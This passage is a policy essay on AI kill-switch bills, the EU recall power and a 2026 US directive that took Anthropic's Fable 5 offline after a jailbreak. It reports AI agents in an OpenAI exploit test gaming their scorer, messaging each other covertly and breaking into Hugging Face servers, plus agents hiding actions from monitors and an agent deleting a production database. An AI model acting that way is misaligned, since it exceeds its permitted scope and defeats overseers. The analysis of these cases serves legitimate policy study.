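But companies have reasons to do more than the minimum. Bhargava told TechTarget that some businesses already ask for something like a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors, so they can stop a system that misbehaves on their own networks. Governments can ask for the same when they buy AI. MeriTalk reported that Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered state officials in September to develop safeguards for buying AI that include considering a kill switch for certain systems. CISA could also raise the legal minimum, since the bill requires it to make new rules on shutdown capability every year.

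Contracts don't solve the whole problem, because a customer negotiates protection against the agents it buys. Hugging Face was the victim of an agent that another company was running. Such a victim has no contract with the company, so it can't demand a shutdown switch in advance. This is the strongest reason for a legal requirement, and it applies to both misalignment and misuse.

Objections about cost and disruption are harder to dismiss. When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyzes prescriptions. Lieu's bill largely avoids that problem, because its thresholds leave out the doctor and probably the company that made the software. But if the software runs on a large company's model, shutting down the model would also stop the prescription checks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026)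 raised similar concerns about business customers. The bill requires CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but it doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh either before issuing an order.

The switch could become a target. A criminal who got control of it could threaten to turn off a system that thousands of hospitals and banks depend on. Large companies presumably can already turn off their own systems, so the danger wouldn't be entirely new, but CISA's standards should cover who can use the switch and how the company checks their identity.

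Thierer also worries that officials could abuse a power to shut down an information technology, and thinks regulating content would raise First Amendment problems. Kennedy's version would avoid much of this by leaving the decision with the company. But the company would then have to choose between its revenue and the safety of people who aren't its customers, possibly on incomplete evidence, and nobody could overrule a decision to wait.

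## Emergency orders that can reach misuse

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work with a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," even if the company had chosen not to act yet. The finding doesn't depend on what the developer or operator intended, and no harm has to have occurred.

### A chatbot that helps a poisoner

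Suppose a jailbreak spreading online reliably gets a commercial chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent and release it in a crowded station. This is misuse, and the weapons part of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk applies. If the help isn't publicly available and an attack could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, the Secretary could issue an order before anyone had made the nerve agent.

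The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary's emergency powers very little. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists today even if any attack is years away. A court would probably require more, since otherwise the Secretary could use emergency powers against any model with a serious unfixed weakness. The sponsors could require that the harm be likely to occur before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

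An order can be limited to particular people, uses or channels of access, or to the period when a specified safeguard is missing. In the station example, the Secretary could stop the chatbot from answering questions about toxic chemicals until the developer had a filter that blocked the jailbreak. For an agent that keeps escaping its tests, the Secretary could suspend internal use and leave the public service running.

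Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill doesn't explicitly require orders to be proportionate. But the Secretary must lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent the imminent risk, which has nearly the same effect once the order is in force.

### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterward. The order must describe the source of the risk, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

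A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a formal hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. These requirements are a useful protection, though the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence," and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

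If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. The order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

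The developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order at any point, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so it could lose its main product for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The public might not know why, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, but Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

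Anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison, which should deter executives whose company could afford the daily fines.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

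### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

A similar EU power has been in force since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission may also request that the provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern."

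The European Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is up to $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine for a single violation.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside the article, doesn't depend on who intended the harm. The Commission could therefore act on the nerve-agent jailbreak, an agent that evades control, or large-scale political manipulation.

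The European process is probably too slow for an agent that is already breaking into networks. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice." Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can also offer commitments during a formal dialogue, and that the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could work well when a provider is willing to fix a weak safeguard.

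The Commission's draft procedural rules allowed it to act faster in urgent cases by keeping a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the provider had broken the rules, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. That power might not have covered a provider that had followed every rule but was surprised by a new jailbreak. The final rules, which govern model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

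### The June 2026 directive

The US government has already forced a company to take models offline because of a misuse risk, without a law written for that purpose. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work.

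Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11.

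The government worried that people who got past Fable's safeguards might misuse its hacking skills to attack banks or power grids. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon."

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone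 by about 10 p.m.

Accounts of the hours before the letter conflict. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said officials had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. But an official quoted in the same article said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company. A written notice of the problem would have settled much of the disagreement.

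### Was using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One authorizes interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a license when an export might serve the military intelligence of particular countries, such as China and Russia. The second provision's limit to particular countries is hard to reconcile with a ban on users from every country, including American allies.

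Anthropic also may not have been exporting anything. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would let Commerce regulate such access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

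Rozenshtein considered the government's position at least plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a hacking tool might count as controlled technology. But this theory supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on the whole model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same point about the letter, which restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

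Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and didn't need other departments' approval. The administration's review process is nominally voluntary, but Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow it.

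### What changed before access returned

Mythos came back first. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations and their foreign employees use it, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days.

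By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. With the new classifier, Anthropic also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick's final letter also mentioned a commitment to report malicious activity.

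Anthropic disputed that Fable had been unusually dangerous. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the shutdown removed very little danger, because other models already posed much the same risk. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, on the examples in Amazon's report. They don't show what a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable with the same technique and another month.

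Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic shared the report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. The Atlantic Council reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter making much the same case as Anthropic.

Officials were also concerned by Anthropic's attitude. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. This concern deserves some weight, because a small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model can do more damage, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. But a company's attitude is a poor reason to cut off its customers, and it gives other companies no rule to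 follow.

### Was a narrower measure available?

The directive was already narrow as written, since it let Americans keep using both models, but it led to a full shutdown because Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from everyone else. Nationality is also a bad test for misuse. If Anthropic had been able to screen users by nationality, an American ransomware gang could have kept its access while a French hospital's security team lost it.

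For Mythos, a narrower measure was almost certainly available. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, whereas Mythos users were known organizations that had deliberately been given weaker safeguards. Commerce restored access to Mythos with a list of approved users, and it could have used such a list from the start. Some weeks earlier, Herrera and Nolan report, the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to the earlier Mythos model. When it asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic. Officials had since come to trust Anthropic less because it had added about 50 organizations to the list, but they could have excluded those organizations.

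Fable was a harder case because anybody might use the jailbreak, so closing a few accounts wouldn't have been enough. The most promising alternative was to disable Fable's cybersecurity work and send those requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, as now happens when the new classifier blocks something. A crude version of this would have annoyed a lot of programmers, but much less than losing the model altogether. Anthropic probably couldn't have built and tested even a crude version in 90 minutes. A shutdown of a few days, followed by a return without the cyber features, would have been easier to defend than 19 days offline.

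According to press accounts, officials also insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many of the security experts Herrera and Nolan describe say no company can currently offer such guardrails, so requiring them would have been a useless condition for lifting the order.

### How section 8 would have changed the case

On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria he would use to lift the restrictions. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu both signed the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Five weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require any emergency order to address both points.

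Lutnick would also have had to determine that Fable posed an imminent risk of harm above the bill's threshold. That would have been difficult if Anthropic described the Amazon report accurately, and easier if Sacks did. Anthropic couldn't have used the bill's public-information exclusion just by pointing to other models.

The bill's hearings and court review would have made little difference, because the episode lasted less than 45 days. Anthropic could have asked on June 13 for the order to be lifted and received an answer by June 27, four days before Fable came back anyway. Under existing law, a customer got to court on the eleventh day. Section 8 would have barred all but constitutional claims until Lutnick issued a final order. Early on, a developer benefits mostly by learning what the government objects to and what would satisfy it.

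Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court couldn't enforce an order issued any other way, and the developer could sue. But these limits apply only if the risk was a substantial part of the official's reason. Lutnick gave no reason in June, and the provisions he cited concern emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could do the same and argue that section 8 never applied. The sponsors should make the test depend on what the government knew and did, as well as the reason it gives.

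The same clause could interfere with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills, a Homeland Security shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable unless the kill switch law expressly referred to section 8. Homeland Security could try to base the order on the covered incident alone, but companies would surely challenge that.

The Atlantic Council proposes a stricter rule for emergency orders. The government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The shorter expiry is sensible. Requiring ongoing harm would be a mistake for weapons, because by the time a nerve agent is causing broad harm, it is too late to take back the instructions for making it.

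Better criteria for jailbreaks would help more. Anthropic is drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These criteria would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. A company shouldn't write the test for its own product, but the Secretary could publish a similar method after consulting people outside the industry. Section 8 would then require the Secretary to apply it before making a full finding.

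### Compared with a trigger limited to misalignment

If an AI agent were shutting down hospitals, officials could restrict its model under section 8 without first finding out whether a person had ordered the attacks, if the expected harm was large enough. They could also act against a model for giving weapons advice before anyone had died, which the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency orders mostly don't allow.

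Section 8 is worse than the AI Kill Switch Act at catching misalignment early. If an agent hides its actions from its monitor, that is a covered incident under the Act even if no one is hurt. Under section 8, the Secretary would have to connect the hidden actions to a foreseeable catastrophe, and often couldn't. The government might not be able to intervene until the agent became much more dangerous.

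A forecast of harm is also easier to abuse than a finding about something that has happened. Logs can often show whether an agent concealed an action, but not whether a jailbreak will lead to a disaster. Commerce and Anthropic saw the same report and disagreed completely about that risk. Anthropic thinks every current model has some jailbreak, so an official who wanted to punish one company could usually find a weakness to cite. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so people were bound to question the government's motive.

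A drafter could keep section 8's procedure and add a second ground for an order, for systems that hide their actions or resist shutdown. That ground would not require a minimum number of deaths, but it should allow only limited restrictions, such as cutting an agent's network access, until the Secretary can show a larger danger.

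## Why drafters may withhold shutdown from misuse

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could apply to misuse. The AI Kill Switch Act's list of covered incidents is mostly about misalignment, and a drafter could narrow it to exclude misuse altogether. Whether that would be wise depends on how effective a shutdown is against a human offender.

### What the sponsors have said

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the kill switch bill in a press release on July 23, 2026. Lieu defended it in a CNBC interview on August 6 and in an article on August 14. None of the three includes a reason for treating misuse differently from misalignment. The sponsors may have given one elsewhere, but for now the arguments for the distinction are inferences from how the two risks work, not reasons they are known to have given.

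The sponsors have sounded as if they wanted to cover both misuse and misalignment. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, a case of misalignment, and to the weak safeguards behind the June directive, which raised a fear of misuse. The bill wouldn't clearly have allowed an emergency order in either case. The break-in began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes. In the second case, nobody had died and Fable had apparently hidden nothing from its monitors, so an official would have had to read the loss-of-control item very literally to issue an order.

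The bill's supporters also mix misuse with misalignment. In the same press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warns that models may soon help people make chemical and biological weapons and that some models have tried to disable their oversight in tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the shutdown power as a response to "a loss-of-control event or catastrophic harm," and "catastrophic harm" would include a catastrophe that a terrorist caused with a chatbot.

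Lieu's August article, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), is mostly about misalignment. Lieu writes that the agent that broke into Hugging Face had no malice and "was just trying to finish its homework." He then asks what happens when someone gives a model "bad intent." He doesn't answer the question, and he seems to use it to make the danger feel more urgent rather than to discuss remedies. The closest he comes to a relevant principle is that officials should restrict a system first and shut it down only when lesser measures won't work. Lesser measures are usually enough against a single criminal, though Lieu doesn't draw that conclusion.

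The bill shows that the drafters had thought about misuse. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists "the misutilization of such system" among the risks that red-teaming looks for. It also directs officials to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when they update which companies the law covers. But the list of covered incidents includes nothing similar. The drafters may have left misuse out on purpose or assumed that the item on unintended conduct covered it.

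The emphasis on misalignment was probably not a reaction to the news. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted that the text is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The June directive was a month old by then, so the most prominent recent case was one of feared misuse.

A sponsor's choice of example is weak evidence. In a statement from Rep. Trahan's office, Representative Houchin used the same break-in to argue for the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders also cover misuse.

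### Removing the user and keeping the model

The simplest argument for withholding shutdown is that a company can cut off a criminal's access without shutting down the model. This argument holds only if the danger comes from him, the company can identify his account, and few other users want the same thing. In that case, closing his account achieves nearly everything a shutdown would. Closing accounts usually doesn't work against a misaligned model, because every copy shares the fault.

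The weak point in this argument is identifying the offender. A banned user can come back with a new email address, and a company may struggle to tell a poisoner from a toxicologist. The kill switch bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to be able to suspend a "use pattern" as well as an account. A company could block every conversation that goes from making a nerve agent to spreading it through a ventilation system, whoever the user is. But a good jailbreak hides the request from the filters that would recognize the pattern. The argument therefore works well for an isolated offender but badly for a jailbreak that thousands of people have seen.

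The ability to cut off a single customer also does not always separate misuse from misalignment. If an agent misbehaves only when one hospital connects it to a badly designed scheduling tool, the developer can cut off that hospital without affecting other customers.

A shutdown also takes the model away from people who have not misused it, which would be a particular problem after a cyberattack. A hospital's security team could no longer use the model to find flaws in its own software, while the attackers would keep any other tools they had.

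But lawful users lose just as much when a model is shut down for misalignment. A pharmacy's prescription checks stop either way, so the disruption to customers can't by itself justify a different rule for misuse. A better argument is that customers gain more from a shutdown when the model is misaligned, because a misaligned agent endangers the people using it. Lieu's article mentions one that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login credentials.

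Shutting down a chatbot because a poisoner used it would take it away from its other customers, who are in no more danger from it than anyone else. They would lose the service for the benefit of the whole public. This can still be fair, as it is when police close a road during a manhunt, but the burden on those customers is a reason to require a larger danger before stopping the model.

### How easily misuse could trigger the power

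Popular models have so many users that some will be planning crimes at any given time. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot each week and one in a million seeks help with a serious violent crime. That makes 100 attempts a week. Under the kill switch bill, one concealed action is enough for an emergency order. If one successful request for weapons advice were also enough, the Secretary of Homeland Security might have grounds for an order nearly every week.

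A drafter can avoid this by setting a higher threshold, such as the 10 deaths or $100 million in damage that the bill already requires for unintended conduct. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, describes that bill as letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. This would suit misuse, because officials could learn about many failed safeguards but stop a model over very few of them.

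A low threshold for shutdown makes more sense for misalignment than for misuse, because one concealed action by a model can reveal a fault in every copy of it, while one man's plan to poison his neighbor is weak evidence of what the next user will do. The frequency of misuse is therefore a good reason to set a higher threshold for it, but not to exclude it from shutdown provisions.

A misuse trigger would also give criminals some influence over the switch. A gang could threaten to use a company's chatbot in an attack unless the company paid, or a competitor could secretly pay someone to publish a jailbreak. Very few people would kill 10 strangers to take a chatbot offline, so this danger is small at the kill switch bill's threshold. It is greater under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, because a jailbreak alone might be enough, and posting one online is easy and hard to trace.

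Criminals could also fake misalignment. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page that cause an agent reading it to hide its actions, and the company might take days to work out why. In both cases, the Secretary's discretion protects the company. Under the kill switch bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so officials can find out who caused an incident before they punish the company for it. A law that required automatic shutdown after certain events would lack that protection.

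Officials could also misuse their discretion. If a company has enough users, an official who dislikes it could nearly always justify a shutdown by citing a crime by someone the company had never heard of. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch," which its supporters abandoned partly because of concerns that government control over the internet could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

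The kill switch bill contains some protection against this. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to a company's servers, so the company would have to carry out any order itself. But a company facing heavy daily fines would usually obey an order before contesting it.

Anthropic proposed a stronger protection in a draft bill it shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, with the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

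Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since its draft would make it much harder for officials to repeat the June directive. Still, although it lost two models because of a feared misuse, it proposed making the government prove its case rather than exempting misuse from shutdown. That is a better safeguard against abuse of the shutdown power, because an official with a grudge can exaggerate a misaligned act as easily as a jailbreak.

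Requiring a judge's approval delays a shutdown. A day's delay may be acceptable if the worry is a pathogen that takes weeks to grow, but it could be far too long if an agent is moving through a hospital's network, whether someone directed it to or it is acting on its own. A drafter could let officials immediately cut off an agent's network access for a short time and require a judge's approval for anything longer or broader.

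### Help already given

A shutdown can't take back instructions that a poisoner has already saved, though it does stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

But people rarely get all the help they need from a model at once. The novices in the biology trial kept asking for help for weeks, and losing access to the model might stop someone halfway through a similar project. If the company knows which account that person uses, though, closing the account would have the same effect.

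This argument separates advice from action rather than misuse from misalignment. If a thief tells an agent to empty people's bank accounts, shutting down the model stops the theft just as it would if the agent had started stealing on its own. If a misaligned chatbot has already persuaded a patient to take a dangerous dose, shutting down the chatbot won't help that patient. A drafter who finds the argument convincing should make it easier to shut down agents than chatbots, whether the harm comes from misuse or misalignment.

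### Other models and open weights

An offender who loses access to one model can try another. If the second model is nearly as helpful, a shutdown seriously disrupts lawful customers while delaying him by only a few hours. But once an operator stops a misaligned agent, nobody looks for a replacement that will do the same damage. The operator may give the job to another company's model, but that model may not have the same fault.

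Open-weight models strengthen this argument, because a government can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. The CNBC report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as quickly catching up with the leading American ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems.

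Lieu told CNBC that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models. Once a company has released its weights, he said, people can change the model however they like, so the government can't work with the company to fix it. This reason is about what a company is able to do, so it applies equally to an open-weight model that is misaligned. Lieu didn't rule out making open-weight models "part of the alert system" later, and a company could at least obey a duty to warn people about a dangerous model. The bill leaves a little room to cover these models, because officials must consider how companies make their weights available when they update its coverage.

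The substitution argument is weaker when one model is well ahead. If the best hosted model can design an attack that free models won't be able to match for six months, and its developer needs two weeks to repair the safeguards, a two-week suspension could do a lot of good. Letting every company use the argument would also create a problem, because three companies with equally dangerous chatbots could each point to the other two, and the government could never stop any of them. The government could order all three to fix the same weakness, but it couldn't recall files from people's computers.

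The size of the gap therefore matters a great deal, and officials can check it by giving the dangerous request to several other models, including free ones, and having specialists compare the answers. Anthropic did something similar in June with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If free models keep catching up, shutting down a hosted model over misuse will become harder to justify. Frequent shutdowns might even make things worse, because some customers would move to open-weight models to avoid interruptions, and developers can't monitor how those models are used.

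### What criminal law can do

Drafters may reserve shutdown for misalignment because the government can threaten a person who uses a model to poison someone with prison, but it can't threaten the model itself. They may therefore see criminal law as an existing remedy for misuse and think that only misalignment needs a new one.

That is true, but some offenders expect to die in the attack, and others live in countries that won't extradite them. Arrests also often come after the harm is done. Governments don't rely on punishment alone for other dangers either. For example, they prosecute poisoners and also restrict who can buy certain chemicals.

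The law can also put pressure on the people behind a misaligned model, so the other half of the argument is too simple as well. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* describes a bill that would let people sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable if they intentionally misused it. Fear of a lawsuit could make a developer more careful about either risk. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, since a company that has caused $500 billion in damage may not be able to pay for more than a small part of it.

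Criminal law is probably the weakest reason for not applying shutdown to misuse. It does support the gentler remedy of closing the user's account where possible, since the police can still deal with that user afterward but cannot fix a fault in a model's weights.

### When the safeguards fail for everyone

Most of these arguments assume that the company has a few bad customers and a product that otherwise works. But if a jailbreak that gets nerve-agent instructions from a chatbot is spreading online, and the developer can't yet block it, closing accounts won't stop the misuse, because other users can immediately do the same thing. The cause is then a fault in the product, present wherever the company offers it, much as it would be if the model were misaligned.

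Lieu's article compares the kill switch to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and cars with serious safety defects. In each case the regulator looks at the product, and nobody has to show that the manufacturer or the customer meant harm. A temporary suspension of the chatbot would be similar.

The toy injures a child during ordinary play, while the chatbot is dangerous only when a criminal attacks its safeguards. But the company sells the chatbot partly on the promise that it will refuse harmful requests, so a chatbot whose safeguards fail resembles a gun safe that opens when anyone taps it in the right place. Only a thief or a curious child would exploit the defect, but a regulator could reasonably tell the manufacturer to fix it. A kitchen knife, which nobody would recall because of stabbings, is a better comparison when the safeguards haven't failed, for example when a swindler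 uses a chatbot to write polite emails.

Another of Lieu's examples, by contrast, is much closer to suspending an account than to shutting down a model. He says that an iPhone has a kill switch because its owner can erase it remotely after a theft, but that switch affects only the stolen phone.

A suspension is also harsher than many recalls, because it cuts off all of a chatbot's users immediately, while drivers can often keep using a recalled car until the garage has a part. But the interruption can be short, because the developer can repair a hosted model for every customer at once. Commerce could also order the repair without a suspension, which would be a better first step for most jailbreaks. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials order developers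 to correct inadequate safeguards.

Other calls for a power to stop models also focus more on the risk than on its cause. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap from the business group Leadership Now Project that would let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Lieu told CNBC that the government should be able to shut down a finished model that turns out to have a "really bad catastrophic risk, or some sort of flaw." A chatbot with a widespread jailbreak fits that description better than it fits the list of incidents his bill covers.

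### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. An official should stop a model if:

**p × H × s > C**

Here *p* is the probability of the harm if the model keeps running, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of the expected harm that stopping the model would prevent, and *C* is the loss that stopping it would cause.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster in the coming week that would kill 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If shutting down the model for the week would cost the company and its customers $200 million, the shutdown is worthwhile when it averts more than 20% of the expected harm.

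Three fractions multiplied together give the averted share:

- **Still preventable:** how much of the harm depends on what the model does from now on.
- **No substitute:** how much of that would not happen anyway through another model or another copy.
- **Beyond narrower measures:** how much of what is left would get past measures such as closing accounts.

The probability, the harm and the cost are the same in every row of this table, so only the averted share changes the result.

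| Case | Still preventable | No substitute | Beyond narrower measures | Share averted | Harm averted | Stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents at many companies start attacking other networks | 90% | 100% | 90% | 81% | $810 million | Yes |
| A poisoner uses an account the company has identified | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.25% | $12.5 million | No |
| A jailbreak works for everyone, and few other models can give the same help | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50.4% | $504 million | Yes |
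| The same jailbreak, but a free open-weight model is nearly as helpful | 80% | 5% | 90% | 3.6% | $36 million | No |
| A misaligned agent has already copied its weights to outside servers | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8.1% | $81 million | No |

Misuse usually does badly on this test because the offender may already have the instructions, can look for another model, and often has an account that the company can close. Each of these facts reduces the benefit of a shutdown, and together they can leave almost none. But a widespread jailbreak passes easily when there is no good substitute.

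Shutting down a misaligned model can also fail the test. In the last row, most of the danger now comes from copies that the company doesn't control. The company might still have good reason to stop its own copies, since they may have the same fault and could cause a separate disaster, but that risk would need its own estimate. Shutdown can also fail the test when the fault is trivial. If a coding agent switches off one failing software test and the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is only $100,000, and a shutdown would cost more than that even if it averted all of the harm.

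The same calculation shows when a shutdown should end. Suppose the developer builds a filter that blocks 90% of uses of the jailbreak in the third row. The last fraction falls from 90% to 9%, and another week offline would avert only about $50 million of harm at a cost of $200 million, so the official should end the shutdown even though the filter is imperfect.

In practice, the probability would be the hardest number to establish. If an official puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the company puts it at 0.1%, the shutdown in the third row averts either $504 million of harm or about $5 million, and neither side can easily prove the other wrong. The three fractions are easier to investigate. Officials can try the request on other models, test whether a filter works, and find out whether the harm needs the model to keep running. A drafter worried about shutdowns for misuse could require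 written findings on those points before an order takes effect. This would stop most bad orders but still let officials shut down a chatbot whose safeguards had failed for everyone.

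## Cases that combine misuse and misalignment

Officials can test fairly quickly whether a filter works or whether another model gives the same help, but finding out whose idea an attack was can take weeks. Sometimes several people and models each contributed part of the idea.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI gave its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. It ran the test in isolated environments and turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that each agent's instructions were to attack one target program through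 one specified flaw.

This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead. About 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages on an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

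Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, and no customer was involved, so it belongs under misalignment. METR later found that the agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined anyway. These findings don't support Fortune's (2026) statement in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking."

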